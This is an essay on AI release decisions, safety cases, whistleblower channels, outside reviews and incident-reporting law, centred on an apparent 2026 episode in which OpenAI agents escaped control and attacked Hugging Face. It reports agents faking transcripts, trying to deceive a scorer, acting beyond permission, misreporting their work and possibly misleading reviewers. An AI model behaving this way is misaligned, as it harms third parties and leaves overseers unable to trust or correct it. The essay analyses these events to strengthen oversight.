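Suppose, using invented rates, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that experts feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to 36%. If 80% of sound updates but only 20% of faulty ones do well in a trial, a good result lowers that chance to 12%, and launching looks defensible. But if the fault is flattery, and flattering updates do well 90% of the time, the same result raises the chance from 36% to 38%. OpenAI seems to have interpreted its trial in the first way, when the second was closer to the truth.

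The company's rules also did not require it to stop a launch because experts had a bad feeling about the model's personality, though their complaint could influence the people in charge. Most of the safety tests that could block a launch concerned malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception mainly to track progress, and it had not yet made research on emotional reliance part of its launch decisions.

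OpenAI's own description of the choice shows that its default was to launch. It needed a reason to withhold the update, and experts' unease that no one could explain wasn't enough. If it had needed a reason to launch, the same unease would have meant another week of conversations with the model, in which someone might well have identified the problem.

The decision was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and experts may have felt uneasy about others that turned out fine. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. OpenAI could learn how much weight such doubts deserve by recording them at every launch and checking them against what happened afterwards.

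OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance, having expected it to be minor.

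The first of these changes is the most useful because it creates a formal process by which an expert's doubts can stop a release. By September 2026, a related rule covered use inside the company. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start working with it.

### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

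For the most severe risks, OpenAI had already begun to treat models more cautiously when the evidence was uncertain. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them. OpenAI now describes a general practice of treating models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it cannot rule that out.

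This kind of precaution changes the conditions of a release without necessarily preventing it. A company that has already built the safeguards therefore gives up fairly little by being cautious, and has less reason to argue about whether a model needs them.

The same doubt was far more disruptive at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, with its announcement of 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. In a post later that month, OpenAI explained that it required its strictest safeguards because Astra models "may have" a critical level of ability. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI stopped these jobs because it could not rule out a critical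 level of ability. If its rule had required proof, they could have continued until the finding of 1 September.

The precaution also inconveniences users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

It also makes the record less clear, because a model that has demonstrated a High ability gets the same label as one that OpenAI merely can't rule out having one, although the two call for different follow-up. The second model needs better tests, but there is little pressure to run them once the safeguards are in place. A developer could keep the two cases distinct by publishing the reason along with the label, as OpenAI did for Astra.

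### Anthropic and the automation of research

It is especially hard to rule out that AI has begun to speed up AI research, because the evidence lies in how a whole company works. People outside the companies worry about this too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports concern about systems that build their own successors, prompted by an account of how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's model development.

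Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At first, it could rule this out with automated tests, because a model that failed short research tasks could not do the whole job. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed so many of these tests that Anthropic no longer considered most of them useful for ruling this out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

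These 16 people knew the work better than any outside tester, but if they had been a random sample of the staff, zero out of 16 would have been consistent with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. They were also judging their own employer's product, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. People probably haven't become better at judging their own speed since then, although the tools have improved enormously.

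In the card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic used a test of sustained twofold acceleration in the overall pace of research. A model could therefore meet it without being able to replace any one employee. This test is closer to what people fear, but it is also harder to measure, because a large gain on one task may have only a modest effect on the overall pace.

Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and a model makes them four times as fast at it. Work that took 100 hours now takes 40 + 60/4 = 55 hours, so research goes 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If coding takes 70% of their time, the same work takes 47.5 hours and the speed-up is 2.1, which is above it. Slow experiments or scarce computing power would lower both results. Few companies could say with confidence whether the right share is 60% or 70%, so two careful analysts with the same data could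 reach opposite findings.

The word "sustained" adds another difficulty. On the day of its release, a model has not been in use long enough to show a sustained effect, so the developer has to forecast the effect or extrapolate from internal use. If the developer waits for several months of data before making the finding, the research it was meant to warn about will already have happened.

OpenAI's thresholds have the same weakness. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. There are two routes to Critical. One is a lagging indicator, which shows up only after the change has happened. It requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, kept up for several months. The other is a leading indicator, an agent that does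 research better than any human scientist. Reviewers who want a warning in time will have to depend mostly on the leading indicator.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, unfavourable test results stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan.

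The model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays the Journal's report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports that she described a trade-off between the improvement and these problems. An agent that pushes through obstacles gets more done, but some of those obstacles are safeguards.

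The case looks like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but with the opposite outcome. Users in a short trial would probably have liked an agent that always finished the job, much as they had liked a model that always agreed with them, but this time OpenAI gave more weight to the bad behaviour. Deception and overstepping permission are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, so the decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let behaviour block a launch.

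Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. OpenAI's public account uses descriptions such as "didn't quite meet" without giving failure rates, the number of tests or the standard the model had to meet. The model could have failed slightly more often than its predecessor or several times as often. If OpenAI published the standard, people could check whether the next model meets it or whether OpenAI has changed it.

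Some news reports also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions OpenAI's decision to shelve the model alongside the supply-chain attacks that AISI found in simulation, but those attacks came from tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model that reached the internet from a training run on 20 September was not GPT-6.1 either.

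AISI also found serious problems with scope in GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released that model. One possible explanation is that developers give most weight to their own results, and OpenAI's tests had favoured GPT-6 but went against GPT-6.1. But OpenAI may have found GPT-6.1 to be much worse. It also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1, since customers could keep using GPT-6, and it made that decision days after pausing training because of an escape. Two decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

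In November OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, but it still gave no figures. It had earlier said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, and AISI has tested a GPT-6.2 Astra. The shelving is good evidence that a bad result can reach decision-makers and change their minds. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, because a developer has little reason to disclose that it shelved a model it never promised.

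### What a summary leaves out

Before a release, most of the senior staff will read a summary of the evidence. Summaries tend to leave out the range around a number and any disagreement about it.

Reports can easily omit the uncertainty range around a result. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a test set, compared with 59% for Sol. If the set contained 200 requests, the true rate could plausibly be between 87% and 95%. With 2,000 requests, it would be between 90% and 93%. The improvement over Sol is large either way, but the wider range means that between 5% and 13% of attempts could succeed, a difference that matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether a second safeguard is necessary.

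Summarising a group's view in one phrase can hide dissent. Suppose seven reviewers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. A summary could truthfully say that they all think danger is unlikely. The median estimate is 2%, but the average is about 8%. If the company should hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, it would release this one based on the median but not based on the average. The average is the better guide if the reviewer who said 40% is as likely to be right as anyone else, and the board would want to know what that reviewer had seen.

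A summary can also list related results separately, leaving the reader to work out how one affects the other. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". In one supporting test, based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model may have become both better behaved and harder to monitor. Weaker monitoring affects how much anyone should trust the finding of better behaviour, because a monitor that reads less of a model's reasoning will also find less wrong with it.

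### Safety cases and recorded objections

The safety case is meant to prevent some of these losses. Its main claim is that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The writer of the case divides this claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that people can defer to the judgment of credible AI advisers.

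This structure shows where evidence is missing. OpenAI's published principles discourage simply telling people what they want to hear, so one smaller claim for the GPT-4o update would have been that the model does not do this. OpenAI would have had no test to attach to that claim. The experts' unease could have been recorded next to it as an objection, with a name beside it, and someone would have had to answer the objection or leave it open for the decision-makers to see.

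Developers can also use numbers to express uncertainty throughout a safety argument. In sketches of safety cases from 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. They also expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Executives would then need a summary, and uncertainty could again be lost unless the summary had to include every unresolved objection.

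OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for decisions about training. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which agents run must have an approved safety case. It describes a system called Control Room, which checks each job's authorisation before the model produces output and refuses all requests if the system breaks down. The software enforces the burden of proof by blocking any job without approval, whether or not anyone has shown that the job is dangerous.

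### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports what they already believe and interpreting unclear evidence as support. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who look for hazards find more of them.

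The loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, supports her argument. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying and treated the safety case as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards in the document were still open, and the customer accepted it without learning how many were open.

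Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on risk, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Other defenders reply to Leveson that any method of judging safety is open to bias, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify trust in critical systems, want people writing safety cases to search for "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false, and to record each one with its answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that starts with the doubts about a claim and raises confidence in it only as evidence removes them.

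This is a good reply about the format, but it leaves open who writes down the doubts. An author who wants approval can list ten weak objections, answer them all and look thorough. Leveson's point therefore still applies to staffing. The objections should come from people who gain nothing from approval, and the author should not be able to delete them.

OpenAI has invited outside assessors to examine safety claims. Apollo Research will examine four, including the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim, so an assessor can look for one rather than having to weigh a general impression of safety. Apollo will also publish the limits of its work, including questions it could not assess.

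Research jobs are harder to handle because there are so many of them. If each needs an approved safety case, researchers will want to reuse old ones, and reviewers will be tempted to approve any that resembles the last. It would be useful for OpenAI to publish the share of safety cases that reviewers send back. A share close to zero could mean that researchers are very careful, or that approval has become a formality, as it had for the Nimrod.

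## How staff warnings and outside reviews reach decision-makers by other routes

The people who approve a release or a training run, and the managers below them, usually have a schedule to keep. An engineer who thinks a test is badly monitored will normally tell a manager, who may have promised the results by the end of the week. Even an entirely honest manager can stop warnings that the company needs.

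Suppose a real problem would do 99 times as much harm as a needless delay. By the formula for pausing after an alert, the company should then act on any warning with more than a 1% chance of being right. But a missed deadline affects the manager directly, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the manager gives that harm only 5% of its true weight, the threshold rises to about 17% (1 / (1 + 0.05 × 99)), and the manager won't pass on a warning with a 10% chance of being right.

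Warnings that managers stop can still reach decision-makers if there is a second route and staff are willing to use it. Suppose managers stop 60 of 100 serious warnings. If staff take half of those 60 to somebody else who listens, the number that get through rises from 40 to 70. If staff are afraid and take only one in ten, it rises to 46.

The quickest alternative is to e-mail an executive, but this identifies the sender, and the executive may be under the same deadline pressure as the sender's manager. An anonymous channel hides the sender's name, though colleagues in a small team may guess it, and anonymity may make it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions. Board members have authority over the executives, but few engineers know a board member. Regulators can demand documents, and the European Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.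 However, an official is unlikely to stop a test running that same night. Journalists can get the whole board's attention, but usually only after the harm has happened. Independent reviewers are the outsiders most likely to understand the technical evidence, but they need the company's permission to see it.

### A warning that reached the top

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. The employees said they worried that the newest models were not properly monitored during tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

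Some parts of this account have better support than others. The reporters viewed messages in which the employees set out their worries, and others in which staff asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees themselves say OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. The newspaper doesn't name them because they had no permission to speak. Unnamed employees also complained more broadly that, over several months, the company brushed such questions aside or acted on them too slowly. The article doesn't date the e-mails, identify the executives who answered, or make clear whether the reporters read the executives' reply or only heard about it.

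OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His published remarks don't dispute that the exchange took place. Pointing to internal channels is a weak answer to people who say they reached the executives without result.

The warning pointed to a real problem, since OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the test that led to the attack. Outsiders don't know how many similar e-mails turned out to be baseless. Even so, the reported reply is hard to defend, because it addressed only the downsides of acting on the warning and not whether the warning was right.

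Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. If so, a warning could reach the people in charge of security without reaching Altman, who normally has the final say on releases.

The May observation of the agents' message board seems never to have reached anyone who could stop the tests, so better channels could have helped there. The e-mails, however, did reach executives, who failed to act on them if the employees' account is right. Another hotline would only have delivered the same message to the same people. A more useful rule would require executives to answer each safety warning in writing, with reasons, and to send every refusal to act to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee might have agreed with the executives,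 but it would have known about the disagreement.

### From non-disparagement clauses to a whistleblower law

OpenAI's staff had less protection in 2024. That May, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. OpenAI apologised, dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo, who now leads a nonprofit and remains a critic, told The New York Times that the recent incidents were in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought other AI companies were not much better.

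In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up such clauses and tolerate open criticism. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed, and for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

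California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a term the law defines narrowly. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

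Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

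These rules might not have helped the two employees who sent the e-mails much. An engineer who builds tests but has no responsibility for risk may not count as a covered employee. (California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but limited monitoring can be dangerous without being illegal.) Someone worried about monitoring also has to decide whether the lack of it amounts to a catastrophic risk before anyone knows what the unmonitored models will do. The duty to inform directors covers reports made through the anonymous channel, so an e-mail to an executive doesn't trigger it.

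A quarterly report can also come too late. OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face attack about 55 days after its staff first saw the message board. If directors receive a report every 91 days, a warning filed at a random point in that cycle has about a 60% chance of reaching them within 55 days.

The two companies' published policies add to the law in different ways. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy covers many kinds of misconduct and includes an anonymous hotline. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to report a breach of the framework or a problem with how OpenAI applies it, and the company promises to investigate. Since September 2026, staff have also been able to flag a possible misalignment incident to senior safety leaders.

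Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board, and the officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about when directors would hear of a problem, but its process covered only breaches of this one policy, while OpenAI's is open to more kinds of complaint. The e-mails would have suited OpenAI's process better, because a test can be badly monitored without breaking any written commitment.

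Staff at both companies are better off than in 2024, when a former employee could lose a large sum of money for speaking out. The letter's request for an independent recipient for warnings is still largely unmet, because SB 53's protections don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

### Two reports on one attack

Outside reviewers can sometimes find what staff missed or were afraid to say. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) announced a review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee and brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and the outside reviewers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

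| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's review |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike | Three researchers, six days on site |
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| What OpenAI's staff knew | Signals in May, June and July | Not among the agreed questions |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
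| Remedies | A detailed plan | Not among the agreed questions |

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. At first it gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that used the message board but didn't join the attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of which they already had. The researchers sensibly tested OpenAI's selection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

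METR's researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR disclosed the problem and said it could not rule out that Sol had misled it on purpose.

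OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's earlier proposal for a broader investigation. It would examine whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The August review was of the narrower kind and left out all three subjects.

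OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. It limited the researchers to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, removed some context about how the main model was trained, and commented on emphasis and tone. The published version opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stood by its findings.

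The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents believed the scorer would reject improperly obtained answers, though OpenAI's version did not check for this. OpenAI's blog post of the same day comes closer to METR and Redwood's explanation. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer.

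The outside researchers also found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small experiments where the agents made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers examined, but a committee that relies on transcripts would want to know which record it is getting.

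OpenAI's report covers much that METR and Redwood could not examine, including the early signals, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the training that encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also says that models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Neither METR nor Redwood saw the report before publication or checked its claims. Readers therefore have an independent account of the agents' behaviour but must rely on OpenAI for a description of the company's own conduct.

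In LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader praised the researchers but argued that OpenAI had gained the publicity of an independent review without the scrutiny. This reader wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another reader complained that OpenAI had restricted the review to 7–13 July. The complaint is nearly right, because the agreed period was longer but the researchers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

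Neither report explains why the team that saw the message board in May did not raise the alarm, or mentions the two employees' e-mails, which became public only a month later. On 25 September, according to The New York Times, another group of engineers and researchers described behaviour that had not been public before. They said agents had tried to message Anthropic's Claude and to use other AI models to get past a website's anti-robot checks.

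### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more access to private information and more editorial independence than in previous reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control, though not to make them very robust. METR published the report on 19 May, a week after the first post on OpenAI's message board and a week before OpenAI's staff are known to have noticed the board. The warning was too general to help anyone find the board, but it was a reason to take the discovery seriously.

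In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Altman soon endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that this left open who would fund them, how much they could see and whom they would report to. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

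Unlike an ordinary tester, an evaluator with a permanent place in the company could see how models behave in real work and how staff respond when something goes wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings.

This requires access to the company as well as its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates, and that the highest level of access for any evaluator on its list included models without safety filters or safety training. Even with such generous access, no test of a model would have revealed the May observation, which was something a team at OpenAI knew. To catch a signal like that, an embedded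 evaluator would need to read incident records and closed alerts, and to speak with staff without a manager present.

The right to publish is harder to settle for embedded evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval after a release if they had tested the public model independently. But most of what embedded evaluators learn will not be public, and if the company can remove anything non-public, as OpenAI could in August, the right to publish may be worth very little. The statement at the top of METR's review is a reasonable compromise, because it lets the evaluator warn readers of an important omission without revealing a secret. A contract should guarantee at least the right to include such a statement and to send the complete version to the board.

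Funding is another difficulty for outside evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model". An evaluator that charges the companies it reviews has a reason to please them. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face review, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and it depends on companies for access to future models. A common fund could help if companies paid into it in advance and couldn't withdraw the money after a bad report, but a company could still refuse to let a critical evaluator return.

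There has been some progress since the pledges. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. The two employees had written to their executives about monitoring. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research, on 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI has separately asked Apollo Research to examine four safety claims. These projects are useful, but neither a three-week test nor a review of a finished document, which starts from what the company chose to include, gives outsiders a standing right to see future warnings.

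Evaluators will also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that, and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and a company has to stop staff from giving away sensitive information.

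Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true, their fear will weaken the new arrangement whatever the reason for the dismissals. An employee who sees another message board may not risk telling an evaluator about it, especially because SB 53 doesn't clearly protect such a conversation. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by stating in its contracts with evaluators what staff may tell them without asking permission, and by giving every employee a copy of those terms.

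## What must be reported to governments and the public, and how late it arrives

When employees and evaluators can't speak freely, outsiders depend on what the law makes a developer report. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). The European Union has its own rules. Each law's definition of an incident also limits what gets reported. If a company's lawyers conclude that an event falls outside the definition, the company has no duty under that law to tell anyone. Legislators also have to write the definition before they know what the incidents will look like.

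### What counts and when the clock starts

| Rules | What a developer must report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | When the developer discovers one | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
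| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | When the developer determines that one has occurred | 72 hours | The state |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | When the developer becomes aware of one | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and national authorities |

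The New York terms are those Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the act in December 2025. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code that spells out the AI Act's general duty to report. OpenAI has signed the code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web.

All these clocks start when the company knows something, but that can be long before anyone there understands it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which doesn't include "discover" in its list of definitions. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when someone with all the relevant information recognises it, while a prosecutor could argue that it is enough for one team to have seen it. In the Hugging Face case, the second reading would start the clock around 26 May and the first on 20 July, about 55 days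 later. New York's wording gives the company even more control over when the clock starts, because the company decides when it has determined something.

Shortening the deadline therefore speeds up reporting less than it seems to. With a 15-day limit from recognition, a report on the attack would have been due about 70 days after the first sighting. With a 48-hour limit, it would have been due after about 57 days, only 19% sooner.

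The public may wait much longer than the government. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined. An incident that the office reviews just after one report would appear in the next, almost a year later, without the company's name.

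The office also screens the reports it receives. It must review those from developers, but it only "may" review those from members of the public. For example, it does not have to review a report from a security researcher who finds an AI agent on a stranger's server.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's definition

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition has four parts, and the table compares each with what is publicly known about the attack. (A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.)

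| Critical safety incident | What the attack had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Any known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, by agents that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
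| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control | Any known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that faked parts of their transcripts | Open to argument |

OpenAI might plausibly have owed a report only under the part about deception. METR and Redwood Research found the faked transcripts, and although the attack began in a test, OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking, not to tempt models into deceiving their developer. A model that escapes and breaks into a company without human direction is also some evidence of greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the tampering it observed never reached the logs its monitors use, so no monitoring was subverted, and that the damage was far from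 catastrophic. Both readings seem defensible, but the developer has to interpret the definition before the state does, and it has little reason to choose the one that requires a report.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Such a rule is easy to apply, because people can usually agree on whether somebody was hurt, and it spares companies from reporting every oddity. But it excludes near misses, which are often the only warning before a disaster. Under a similar rule, NASA would not have had to report problems with the O-rings until Challenger broke apart.

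Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have had less room to delay reporting until it was certain.

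The European code fits the attack better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. If the code covers the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, OpenAI had until about 25 July to inform the AI Office. But the code also has a gap. The Next Web points out that none of its categories cleanly fits the roughly 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents wrote on a dormant German-language wiki.

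### Proposals to widen the rules

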